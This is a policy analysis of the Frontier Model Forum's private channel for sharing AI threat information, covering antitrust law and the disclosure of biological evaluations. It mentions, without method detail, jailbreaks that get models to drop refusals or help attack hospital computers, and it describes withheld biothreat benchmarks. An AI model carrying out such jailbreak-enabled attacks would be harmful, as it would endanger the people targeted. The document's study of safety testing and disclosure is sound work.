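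On a narrow reading, companies couldn't share evaluation methods under these rules. The third category consists of capabilities, and the Forum's examples are all things a model might do, not ways of testing whether it can. The list of permitted uses doesn't widen the category, because it applies to information a company has already received. A firm may be free to use a jailbreak in its evaluations even if other firms can't send it an evaluation method. The Forum also describes the scope as deliberately narrow, and scaffolding may be the kind of intellectual property that the channel is supposed to protect.

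The broad reading relies on looser wording in the same documents. In February the Frontier Model Forum said members may share information about capabilities, and in May it required only that shared information "relate to" one of the categories. Scaffolding that reveals a cyber capability relates to that capability in the ordinary sense. The scaffolding is also part of the finding, because recipients can't interpret a result of six out of ten without knowing how the sender obtained it.

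The permitted uses partly support the broad reading, because model evaluations and safety research both involve testing. But shared jailbreaks would also improve safety tests, so the Forum could have had only jailbreaks in mind.

The safety protocols that the Forum says its members exchanged are better evidence. A protocol is a way of working, not a flaw, a threat or a capability, so if members shared protocols under the agreement, they already interpret the categories loosely. The evaluation datasets are weaker evidence because they concern dual-use prompts and probably test how a model responds to risky requests more than how much it can do.

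At least one kind of elicitation method clearly fits, because testers can use a jailbreak to get past a model's refusals. But a jailbreak only unlocks what the model can do with the tools and computing budget it already has. The other elicitation methods are harder to place:

| Information | Does it fit a category? |
|---|---|
| A jailbreak that stops a model from refusing | Yes, as a vulnerability |
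| A finding that a model can attack a network without help | Yes, as a capability of concern |
| The scaffolding and computing budget behind that finding | Unclear |
| A general technique that raises scores on most tasks | Probably not, unless the sender links it to a dangerous capability |

Lawyers are likely to favour the narrow reading in doubtful cases. Meserole told the subcommittee that antitrust concerns had kept the members from even discussing how to counter distillation, according to the transcript in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

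Both readings fit everything the Forum has published, and only the text of the agreement could show which is right. The answer depends on how the agreement defines information about a capability, and whether it excludes trade secrets or testing methods. Even if it allows members to share elicitation methods, they may never have done so. Sharing is voluntary, and the Forum hasn't named any elicitation method among the things members have exchanged.

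### Sharing, reporting and responding

In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, which people often confuse. Suppose a researcher at a member company discovers a jailbreak that gets a model to help with attacks on hospital computers. If the company warns other developers before anyone exploits it, that is information sharing. If criminals then use it against a hospital, the law may require the company to notify a government authority within a fixed time, which is incident reporting. Incident response is containing the damage, for example by closing the criminals' accounts and blocking the technique.

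Information sharing is continuous and goes in several directions, while an incident report follows a particular event and usually goes from a company to an authority. Incident response begins as soon as someone identifies the incident and is mainly the job of the developer's own technical, legal and security staff, who may call in outside specialists or government agencies.

The private channel is only for sharing information. The Frontier Model Forum stated that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting, in slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on 14 May 2026.

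The Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting. It argues that companies would share less if using a sharing channel could trigger a legal duty to report. It also worries that broad reporting rules would make serious incidents harder to spot among minor ones. It would therefore leave most near misses and early warning signs to voluntary channels.

The argument about incentives is reasonable, but the Forum's members are also the companies that would have to file the reports. Under this arrangement, all six could know about a near miss without any government knowing, unless one of them chose to brief an agency. The Forum counts such briefings as information sharing, but they are also voluntary.

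A law could reduce the conflict by requiring companies to report the event itself while protecting what they tell each other about it. The Forum calls for clearer legal protection for sharing but doesn't discuss how to combine that protection with a duty to report near misses.

### Letting in other companies

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum said it planned to try sharing information with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers. It described this as widening participation in the existing agreement, so new participants would presumably accept the same categories and limits on use without becoming members. In May it said it was still working on the expansion and exploring ways to share information with governments. It also described the exchange among its own members as a pilot.

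The main argument for letting in more companies is that attackers can choose their target. If a jailbreak works on the models of eight developers and only six of them know about it, an attacker can still use it against the other two. The Forum hasn't named any candidates, but xAI and Nvidia are large American AI companies that were not among the six members Meserole listed in June 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that both signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI safety in September, alongside four of those six members.

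Each new participant, however, is another possible source of a leak. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each company has a 2 per cent chance per year of leaking shared information, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.98^6, or about 11 per cent, with six companies, and about 18 per cent with ten. The risk would rise with membership at any realistic figure. The Forum could limit the damage by giving newcomers access only to information about vulnerabilities, where a quick warning is most useful. It hasn't said whether it plans to do this.

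It also hasn't announced that the pilot has begun. In his June testimony, Meserole urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones, and asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. He said all the members were party to the agreement but didn't mention any outside participants.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page listed three documents about the channel that month, the latest of which was the May brief. The Forum had promised in that brief to provide more updates over the following months, but its publications list for September included no new ones.

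The Jailbreak Rating Framework, released in the autumn, could make the channel more useful by letting members sort shared jailbreaks by severity. The Frontier Model Forum didn't say in its announcement whether members would use the framework that way, or whether the framework drew on jailbreaks they had already shared.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that these three Forum members are also planning a separate safety standards body without government oversight. They hope to launch it by early 2027, it says. A body that sets testing standards would have reason to ask its members how they run their tests.

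## Does antitrust caution explain how general the guidance is?

Antitrust law limits what the Forum's members can tell each other, as the Forum has told Congress. But the legal risk comes mainly from what competitors share privately and what they agree to do. A trade association runs much less risk when it publishes a test method openly. Antitrust caution could therefore explain why the guidance has no common pass marks or release conditions, but it doesn't explain well why the guidance lacks details on how to run a test.

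### What US law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits agreements between separate firms that restrain trade. Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the courts read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. They treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, including agreements between competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. Firms can't defend these agreements by showing that they did no harm or had a good purpose.

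Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, in three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The firms can then show that it has a benefit for competition, such as a better product. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the firms could have achieved the same benefit with less harm to competition.

Plenty of cooperation between competitors passes this test. For example, more than 50 chemical companies share assessments and audits of their suppliers through a programme called Together for Sustainability. *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry*, on Mondaq, a site that republishes articles by law firms, includes the programme among collaborations that are not automatically illegal. A restriction that would be unlawful alone can also be lawful as part of a legitimate joint project, if the project reasonably needs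 it. Lawyers call such a restriction an ancillary restraint.

The possible damages are large enough to make lawyers cautious about small risks. Anyone who loses money because of a violation can sue for three times the loss, and each firm that took part is liable for the whole amount. If customers proved that an exchange among six developers cost them 100 million dollars, they could collect 300 million from any one of the six. Even a 1 per cent chance of that would mean an expected cost of 3 million dollars, as much as the Forum's operating revenue for 2025.

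### When sharing information breaks the law

Competitors can weaken competition just by keeping each other informed. Suppose a developer is choosing whether to launch a model in March or June. Rushing for March would cost it $3 million. Waiting would cost it $8 million in lost sales if a rival launches in March, which it thinks is 50% likely. The expected cost of waiting is therefore $4 million, so the developer rushes. If the rival privately tells it that it can't launch before June, that expected cost falls to zero and the developer waits. Customers then get the model three months later, although neither firm promised anything. Courts look for this effect when competitors exchange information.

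Three cases set out most of the law. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes in the south-eastern United States told each other, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted to a particular customer. The Supreme Court found a violation even though the firms hadn't agreed to stick to those prices, because 18 firms made about 90 per cent of the region's boxes, their boxes were much alike, and the exchanges kept prices from falling as far as they otherwise would have.

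In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), plasterboard makers had telephoned each other to check the prices they were offering customers. The Supreme Court said that exchanging price information can sometimes make a market more competitive, and that the effect depends mostly on the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. It also ruled that prosecutors in a criminal antitrust case must prove intent.

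In the third case, *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), an employee alleged that 14 oil and petrochemical companies had exchanged detailed salary information and used it to hold down the wages of professional staff. A federal appeals court allowed her case to go ahead. The court considered how recent the information was, whether it identified individual firms, and whether it was public. Employers could use the salary data to avoid outbidding each other, and employees couldn't see it to compare offers.

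Public access to the data had helped the defendants in an earlier case, *Maple Flooring Manufacturers' Association v. United States* (1925). The trade association circulated average costs and figures on past sales, and its statistics also appeared in trade journals that most buyers read. The Supreme Court found no violation.

An exchange is therefore riskiest when the information is current or about the future, identifies a particular firm, stays private, and concerns something firms compete on, such as prices, output, costs or strategy. Risk also rises when a market has few sellers, and few companies can build frontier models. Six of them belong to the Forum. Members can't do much about the number of sellers, but they can control what they exchange and who sees it.

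### The missing federal guidelines

For more than 24 years, companies could consult the Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice published in April 2000. The guidelines covered research agreements and information exchanges. Mondaq's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* recounts that they also included "safety zones", conditions under which the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration. One zone applied if the participants together held no more than 20 per cent of the market, a share the Forum's members would probably exceed for frontier models.

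The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. They had no replacement ready, so they encouraged businesses to read the statutes and case law instead, according to Mondaq's *FTC and DOJ Request Public Comments*.

Lawyers had already lost a more precise rule of thumb in 2023, when the two agencies withdrew their policy statements on health care. Companies in other industries had also used the statements' test for information exchange. An exchange was normally safe if a third party collected the data, the data were more than three months old, and each published statistic combined figures from at least five firms, with no firm contributing more than a quarter of it. The Forum could have met those conditions by collecting one old test score from each of its six members and circulating the average.

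In February 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department opened a public inquiry into new guidance on collaborations, listing information and data sharing as a possible subject. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the withdrawal of the earlier guidance had "left millions of businesses in the dark". Comments closed on 24 April. *In a Once-in-a-Generation Opportunity, the FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment*, by the law firm Cadwalader, proposes that new guidance cover how companies develop AI as well as how they use it.

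According to *The Prompt* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, the agencies were still working on new guidelines in July. On 17 November, contributors in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether cooperation on AI safety fits existing law or needs clearer guidance from the agencies.

New federal guidelines wouldn't remove all the risk, because state governments and private parties can also sue. The attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia sent the inquiry a joint comment, which Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations* summarizes. They want courts to keep judging collaborations case by case under the rule of reason and oppose exceptions for particular industries. They also say information sharing needs particular attention, and they argue that an ancillary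 restraint must be reasonably necessary to the lawful project it accompanies.

### Stronger protection for cyber threats

Companies that share information about cyberattacks have more antitrust guidance to rely on. In April 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said in a policy statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They meant technical material such as signs of an attack and defensive measures. They distinguished this from information about prices, output, costs, customers or business plans, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains.

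Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts private companies from antitrust liability when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. The exemption also protects companies from private antitrust lawsuits, whereas a policy statement only describes how two agencies intend to act.

The exemption may not last, however. Congress passed the Act for ten years, let it lapse at the end of September 2025, and then revived it through temporary extensions. According to Hendrix, Andy Ogles, who chaired the House hearing in June 2026, still spoke of the Act as a source of federal authority. The extension in place at the time ran only to 30 September 2026, so the exemption protects later exchanges only if Congress has renewed the Act again.

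It also fits AI models imperfectly. The Act counts a method of defeating a security control as an indicator, so a jailbreak could qualify. But the Act defines security controls as measures that protect an information system and the information in it. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to grow a pathogen doesn't damage the chatbot's system or steal anything from it, so a careful lawyer might conclude that the exemption doesn't apply. The case for the exemption is stronger if the jailbreak gets the model to attack other computers. The Act doesn't cover the results of testing a model's biology capabilities.

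Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that notify the government of a joint research project can limit their liability to the actual loss, which would cut the 300 million dollars in the earlier example to 100 million. Courts must also judge the project by the rule of reason. The Act doesn't protect exchanges of cost, sales or price information that the project doesn't need. *AI Pacing Agreements*, from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes such safe harbours as only partial protection for AI developers who want to coordinate the pace of their work.

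### What officials said in 2026

The argument over AI safety cooperation became much more public in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow frontier model development until safety research caught up. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow down as a limit on output or innovation.

Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation and also want antitrust exemptions so that they can agree on limits to AI development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Mondaq's article on AI safety reports that he called this combination "moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from new competitors.

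Other current and former officials were also doubtful about an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought existing law could accommodate coordination on safety and offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern. He also alluded to the 2014 cyber statement. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that companies don't need an exemption to work together on safety and security because the law doesn't prohibit it. According to Mondaq, the Justice Department was reportedly considering updated guidance.

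Ferguson's suspicion was about limits on development, so it has little bearing on whether the Forum could publish advice on elicitation. Kanter's argument is more relevant, because if he is right, a lawyer who stopped the Forum from publishing a test method would be too cautious. Antitrust caution could still explain why the guidance is so general, since lawyers respond to the risk they perceive, and they have had no federal guidelines since 2024 to tell them what is allowed.

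A company can reduce that uncertainty by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge a proposed activity. The letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, but requesting one would be a practical way to find out whether the department objects to, for example, a shared method for testing research-engineering ability.

### European law

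The members also sell in the European Union, where Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and less formal coordination that restrict competition. The European Commission can treat a private exchange about future prices or output, even at a single meeting, as an infringement without proving that it had any effect. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are less strict about genuinely public information, which customers can get as easily as competitors can. Companies can also defend a restriction by showing that consumers share in its benefits, a defence that might suit a safety project. Infringements can be very expensive. In 2020 the Commission fined several buyers of ethylene, a chemical used to make plastics, a total of 260 million euros for coordinating their negotiations with sellers. By mid-2026, according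 to Mondaq's article on the chemicals industry, sellers' damages claims had reportedly passed 10 billion euros.

### What the Forum says about antitrust

The Forum's clearest statements on antitrust are about private information-sharing. In its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum said that its legal and technical infrastructure had supported confidential exchange while "ensuring antitrust compliance". It used the same phrase in May, when it also said that legal ambiguity about what companies can share may undermine sharing.

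Meserole was more specific in Congress. In his written testimony for the hearing on 4 June 2026, he asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and added in a footnote that guidance on adversarial distillation would be "especially valuable". He also asked for clarity about when the public might get access to sensitive information that companies voluntarily give the government. The House published his testimony in a file of witness statements that opens with Joyce's *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (2026).

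He didn't ask for an exemption or mention business review letters in his request. This fits his promise not to lobby for specific measures, although asking for guidance on a subject that matters commercially to the members comes fairly close to such lobbying.

Representative Vince Fong asked about the spread of Chinese models. Meserole replied that the information needed to counter distillation is scattered across many companies. He said the Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even in discussing how to identify distillation, and that its members had not discussed how to counter it.

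The distinction between identifying distillation and countering it makes legal sense. Companies can identify distillation by exchanging technical signs that someone is copying a model. They might counter it by agreeing to cut off the same customers or impose the same limits on use, but competitors can break the law by jointly refusing to deal with someone. Distilled models also compete with the members' own products, so a plaintiff could argue that the members were protecting their sales.

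Meserole's testimony is the best evidence that antitrust law has affected what the Forum does, because he said under oath that a conversation hadn't happened. But he had a reason to emphasise the problem, since he was asking for guidance on it. His example was also a possible joint response to a commercial threat, which is very different from published guidance on how to run a capability test.

Export control law, the other subject of his request, also gives companies a reason to publish. US export rules can apply when a company gives controlled technology to a foreign citizen, even inside the United States, but they generally don't apply to published information. A member worried about either antitrust or export law would usually be safer putting a test method on a website than sending it to five competitors.

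### Four kinds of information, from low risk to high

The factors in the cases can help rank the kinds of information members might want to share. The ratings here are judgements, since no court has ruled on any of these exchanges.

| Information | What a competitor learns | Risk if shared privately | Risk if one firm publishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a jailbreak | A flaw that may also affect its own model | Low | Very low |
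| Elicitation recipe | A technical method, and perhaps something about costs | Low to moderate | Very low |
| Planned model's test scores | How strong a rival's next product will be | High | Low to moderate |
| Planned release date | When the rival's product will arrive | Very high | Low, unless the firm is signalling to rivals |

A jailbreak report resembles the technical threat information described in the 2014 statement. It contains no prices or plans, and each recipient can decide for itself how to respond. The antitrust risk would increase if the companies agreed not to sell a particular feature until all of them had fixed the flaw.

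An elicitation recipe is also technical, and sharing one would be fairly easy to defend under the rule of reason, because better tests reduce the chance that a dangerous model reaches the public. A lawyer might worry that a recipe that includes the computing budget reveals something about costs, although anyone can estimate those from public prices. A lawyer might also worry that if developers pooled all their techniques, each would have less reason to invent new ones, which could weaken competition in research.

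The test scores of a planned model are much more sensitive because they reveal how strong a particular firm's next product is. A rival that learned the model was weak could delay its own launch, as in the March and June example. Companies can reduce the risk by sharing scores only after release, giving them to an independent reviewer, or circulating an average.

Each of these methods makes the information less useful for safety. Suppose six developers test their next models on a dangerous skill, and a score of 50 would be cause for concern. If five models score 20 and one scores 80, the average of 30 hides the high score. If results are shared only after release, the warning comes late. An independent reviewer could see the individual scores in time, but could not pass them on to the other developers without creating the same legal problem. The reviewer might instead say that one model in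 development had reached the level of concern, without naming the developer or the score. With only six members, the others might guess which developer it was.

Antitrust caution affects the agreement's third category, capabilities of concern, more than the other two. It could explain why the Forum's examples of what members have shared are mostly jailbreaks and other material about attacks and defences. But the examples would look the same if members wanted to keep the strength of their next models secret.

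Release dates carry the highest antitrust risk. Competitors that privately exchange their plans can avoid racing each other without a formal agreement, and if they agree on dates or a slower schedule, a court could treat it as a per se illegal limit on output. A company can normally announce its own release date publicly, because customers use the announcement to plan, but the FTC occasionally pursues public statements aimed at competitors. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, which had used an investor call to describe the terms on which it would end a price war.

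Companies also publish threat information about their own products. Joyce told the subcommittee how a criminal group had used an AI model to help develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. Google had published its findings on that case before the hearing, so every rival could read them without any agreement between competitors.

### Testing the explanation against the guidance

If antitrust caution had shaped the April 2025 report, the Forum would probably have avoided revealing individual firms' current practices unless the firms had already made them public. The report is consistent with this, as is the list of members' benchmarks in the February 2026 cyber report.

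Antitrust caution explains why the guidance doesn't name companies, and perhaps why the Forum doesn't say how many members follow a practice. It doesn't explain why the guidance has no rule for combining several attempts at a task, or no list of settings that every evaluator should report. Neither would reveal any firm's plans, and customers and smaller developers could use them too. OpenAI published two settings that greatly improved its model's score on a puzzle benchmark, so a member can evidently disclose this kind of information on its own.

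The legal difficulty might come earlier, when the Forum is preparing a document. To write a detailed guide, staff from competing firms would have to tell each other privately how their own companies currently test models. A lawyer might advise them to discuss only general principles, and the published text could then be general too.

However, the Forum could avoid much of this problem by collecting information from each firm separately. It already used interviews, along with workshops, for its July 2024 brief. Forum staff or an outside contractor could combine the answers, remove the names and publish the result without any member seeing another's answers. Lawyers could also attend the meetings and stop any talk of release plans. On some topics, the Forum could recommend good practices without asking its members what they do, because METR and the UK's AI Security Institute have already published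 useful advice on separating development tasks from test tasks and on choosing computing budgets.

#### Common pass marks and release conditions

The legal concern is more serious for rules about what to do with a test result. Suppose all six members agreed not to release any model that scored above 50 on a cyber test until it had certain safeguards. They would be limiting what they sell, and if the safeguards took four months to build, customers would wait that long for the model. The members would probably say the agreement protected the public, and they might be right.

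The Supreme Court considered a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society prohibited its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The Court rejected this because the rule of reason doesn't allow competitors to argue that competition itself is bad for the public. A developer who defended a joint delay by saying that competition makes companies release models too early would be making much the same argument.

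Common technical standards are usually easier to defend under antitrust law. A voluntary standard can help buyers compare products, and courts normally judge it by the rule of reason, although firms can break the law by manipulating the process to exclude a rival. The Forum could therefore publish a suggested pass mark and let each developer decide whether to use it. It would face more legal risk if members promised to use the mark or punished those who didn't.

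The Forum's documents largely fit this boundary. They describe shared thresholds in broad terms but let each developer decide whether a model has crossed one. The Jailbreak Rating Framework uses numerical scores, so lawyers evidently don't object to every common number, but it doesn't require a response to a high rating. Mondaq's article on AI safety advises companies to preserve independent decision-making when they cooperate, and the Forum's repeated statements that developers may adapt the guidance to their own circumstances preserve that independence.

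The guidance may be general for reasons other than antitrust caution. The Forum says nobody has established how much evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold, which would be a good reason to leave out a pass mark even if there were no antitrust law. The lack of decision rules is consistent with legal caution but doesn't prove it.

#### Subjects and dates

If antitrust caution keeps the guidance general, the guidance should also be more specific where the law protects sharing. The Forum's guidance is more specific on cyber risks than on biology, and companies have more legal protection for sharing cyber threats, but that protection doesn't closely match the extra detail. The 2015 exemption covers attack indicators and defensive measures, while much of the extra detail in the cyber report is a list of public benchmarks, which needs no exemption.

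Autonomous AI research is a harder case. A member's results on tests of this ability could show how quickly it will be able to improve its next model, so lawyers would have good reason to stop members from discussing them. But the Forum could publish a set of tasks, such as the 20 research-engineering tasks described earlier, without any results, and antitrust law doesn't explain why it hasn't.

The dates give this explanation some support at first. The Forum wrote "We recommend" throughout its July 2024 brief, while the federal guidelines were still in force. It published the more tentative *Frontier Capability Assessments* four months after the agencies withdrew the guidelines. Without them, a lawyer might well have asked for softer language.

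But in March 2025, also after the withdrawal, all the members signed the agreement to exchange information privately, which is legally riskier than publishing a test method. In July 2026, with no new guidelines in place, the Forum again gave firm advice, this time on reporting the results of tests in different languages. It told evaluators to report results by elicitation method. The April 2025 report had not given that advice, though doing so would have been just as lawful then.

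## Do concerns about hazardous information explain it?

The Forum has explained its thinking on hazardous information more fully than its thinking on antitrust. It had good reason to hold back test questions and some elicitation methods. But concerns about hazardous information don't explain much of the vagueness in its guidance. For example, the guidance leaves the human baseline open, even though the baseline is on the Forum's list of things to publish.

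### Three tiers of disclosure

The list is in the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), a brief from March 2025 that reflects preliminary thinking across the member firms. It sorts information from biological evaluations by who should see it:

| Tier | Audience | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Anyone | Research question; scientific domain; general method; full methods and results for public benchmarks; profile of participants; models tested\*; example tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; limitations |
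| 2. Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators | Full threat models\*; in-depth methods; detailed analysis of results\*; model enhancements\* |
| 3. Private | Those who have to deal with the risk, such as the developer | Specific vulnerabilities\*; training data; private datasets |

An asterisk means that the tier may change with the results.

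The public tier covers a fair amount. The Forum wants reports to include an example question, with dangerous details such as the name of a virus removed. Reports should also describe the participants' expertise, state how well humans did and discuss the study's statistical power. The Forum is stricter about uplift studies, whose detailed methods should be shared only within trusted networks or kept private.

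Some information can become public later. A developer might reveal a vulnerability after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

The asterisks matter because a developer that would normally publish its main findings might keep most of them private if a model crossed a capability threshold, and report only an overall level of risk. The public record would then be most detailed for the reassuring results. If a developer ran ten assessments and three caused concern, outsiders could check only the seven that mattered less. An attacker might also learn something from the missing results if the developer usually published more.

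Some experts told the Forum that a developer should be more open when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A model that can't do something gives an attacker little to exploit, and the public needs to be able to check a claim that justifies a release.

### Attention hazards

The brief distinguishes information hazards from attention hazards, where a publication increases a risk by drawing people's attention to it. For example, if a city announces that it is worried about bicycle theft at one railway station, thieves learn where to go, even though the announcement doesn't explain how to open a lock. The Frontier Model Forum worries that reports on biological tests could similarly make people aware of how they might misuse AI.

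The concern that a report could draw attention to ways of misusing AI is a good reason not to advertise that a particular model has weak safeguards, but a much weaker reason to withhold general advice on testing. The Forum, its members and several governments already say publicly that AI might help people make biological weapons, and publishing a recommended number of participants for a trial would hardly add to the attention. The concern is also almost impossible to test, because nobody can count the people who got an idea from a report. Almost any publication draws some attention, so a cautious reviewer could use the concern to hold back nearly anything.

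The Forum deals with this uncertainty by letting information move to a wider audience only when there is "high confidence" that this won't create an information or attention hazard. Anyone who wants to publish therefore has to show that publication is safe, and if a disagreement isn't resolved, the information stays with the smaller audience.

### Where elicitation methods fall

Elicitation is the clearest example of that default. The Frontier Model Forum calls elicitation techniques "model enhancements", gives scaffolding and fine-tuning as examples, and puts them in the trusted tier. It accepts that readers need this information to interpret a score and that the information helps others reproduce a test. But it worries that publication could draw malicious users' attention to dangerous capabilities and help them misuse a model.

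According to a footnote, many experts thought developers should disclose these techniques publicly, but there wasn't enough consensus to put them in the public tier. The Forum hasn't said who disagreed or how much agreement it would have needed.

The footnote also suggests a compromise. Developers might publish how many hours they spent on elicitation, or a general principle such as giving the model tools, and keep the details for trusted experts. The main table makes this less clear by putting even "high-level" enhancements in the trusted tier. Still, the compromise would work for most subjects. The April 2025 report on capability assessments, published five weeks later, could have recommended that developers report their hours, but it didn't.

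The brief also supports the broad reading of the information-sharing agreement, in which a member could privately send the others its elicitation methods, such as scaffolding, along with a finding. The trusted networks it describes include other AI developers, and another footnote mentions the Forum itself as a network through which evaluators might share proprietary test datasets. The Forum published the brief ten days before it announced the agreement. The brief isn't part of the agreement, though, and it isn't evidence that any member has shared methods this way.

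### Gaming, leaks and expert review

The Forum had already advised evaluators on disclosure in its July 2024 brief on early best practices. The brief favours openness about data, methods and analysis so that other researchers can reproduce a test, judge its validity and agree on what the results mean. Besides information hazards, it gives two reasons for withholding details. Developers with bad intentions could game a test if they knew its design, and published questions could leak into the training data of later models.

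Both problems affect tests on any subject, so they could justify keeping some research-engineering tasks secret. They are less relevant to advice on method. Publishing a recommendation to run each task ten times, for example, gives a model no answers to memorise. Secrecy also doesn't stop a developer from gaming a test it runs on its own model, because it already knows the questions, the scoring and the pass mark.

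The Forum suggests publishing some of the prompts or data and hiding the rest, which also lets evaluators detect leaks. Suppose a test has 200 questions of similar difficulty, and its designers publish 40 of them, chosen at random. A later model gets 80 per cent of the public questions right and 55 per cent of the hidden ones. The standard error of the difference is √(0.8 × 0.2/40 + 0.55 × 0.45/160), or about 7 points, so a gap of 25 points is very unlikely to be chance. The model has probably seen the public questions, and evaluators should rely on its score on the hidden ones.

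According to its *AI-Bio Workstream* page, the Frontier Model Forum publishes biology materials only after "careful review and deliberation by domain experts", because publications about AI and biological threats can create information and attention hazards. The page doesn't name the experts or say what they have rejected. The Forum also reviews its materials on safety frameworks, but it doesn't give hazards as the reason.

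### The Virology Capabilities Test

The AI Safety Fund paid for two biological benchmarks whose developers had to decide what to release. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can help solve practical problems in virus research. It has 322 questions, some with original photographs and microscope images. The Frontier Model Forum said in a June 2025 update, *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, that the dataset was available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers working on AI and biology.

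Developers have reported useful results even when access to a test is limited. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new AI model, includes results from a second version of the test, which it dates 24 July 2026. The report states that this version has 279 questions, that the developer used only the 107 that don't need images, and that the results should not be treated as performance on the whole test. Another developer with access could run the same 107 questions and compare scores, and ordinary readers learn nothing dangerous from the report.

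They can't compare the scores with results from the first version, however, because the questions have changed. Anyone without access also has to trust that SecureBio's questions measure what they should.

### The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark

Nemesys Insights, a research company, led the development of the second benchmark, which covers bacterial threats. The Frontier Model Forum said in June 2025 that the work was complete but the dataset, the implementation tool and the research papers were waiting for an information hazard review. The Forum repeated this almost word for word in its annual report that December.

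Three papers appeared on 9 December 2025. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) breaks the threat down into categories, elements, tasks and queries, with the prompts for the model at the lowest level. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers reduced more than 7,000 candidate prompts to 1,010 by removing duplicates and checking whether each prompt could reveal help beyond what ordinary search tools provide.

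The last paper, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), reports a trial run on one model. Fifteen experts rated the model's answers, including for accuracy, completeness and safety. The paper gives the rating scales, the formula that combines the scores, and two cut-offs for the three scales that run from 0 to 10. A cautious user of the benchmark would worry about an answer rated 6 or more, and a more tolerant user about one rated 8 or more. About 10 per cent of the answers reached the lower cut-off on all three scales, and 1 per cent reached the higher one.

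The team didn't publish that paper's 1,010 prompts, and there was no sign of a public release by November 2026. It also built the benchmark without an answer key, partly to reduce the hazard. As a result, a computer can't mark the answers, and anyone who runs the test needs several specialists.

Ackerman and colleagues also withheld the name of the model, which refused only about 8 per cent of the prompts, because they worried that naming it would direct people to it. The model was open-source, and the Forum's March brief gives conflicting advice on naming such models. One passage recommends naming a model that is already publicly available, so that outside security experts can help reduce the risk. A later passage advises against naming a model if the results reveal a weakness that could significantly increase biological risks.

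The two benchmarks are a useful comparison because their developers withheld or restricted the questions but published how many there were and what they covered. The bacterial team also published how it scored the answers. If hazard alone had shaped the Forum's guidance, it would probably give precise advice on method and leave out only the dangerous content. But the Forum's biosafety thresholds have no scores, while a team studying bacterial weapons published numerical cut-offs after planning a hazard review.

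### The case for telling outsiders more

When a developer withholds a test, even for a good reason, outsiders can't tell whether the test was any good. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, argue that developers' reports on their models often leave out basic details of their methods. Some developers change a public benchmark substantially without clearly explaining how. The paper compares the risk from incomplete reporting to cases in other industries where companies used flawed or selective evidence to reassure the public, such as Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests.

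STREAM is a reporting standard with 28 criteria for chemical and biological benchmarks. A report can earn full, half or no credit on each. The developer must say how many questions it used, who or what marked the answers and how many times it ran the test, and must describe its elicitation techniques in sufficient detail. It must also state which scores, if any, would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether it chose them before running the test.

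McCaslin and colleagues accept that some details are too dangerous to publish. A developer can leave them out without losing credit if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that body in its report. The team consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies, and changed or removed criteria that advisers flagged as sensitive. Two members of the team work at SecureBio, which restricts access to its own virology test, so people who take biological hazards seriously can evidently support detailed reporting.

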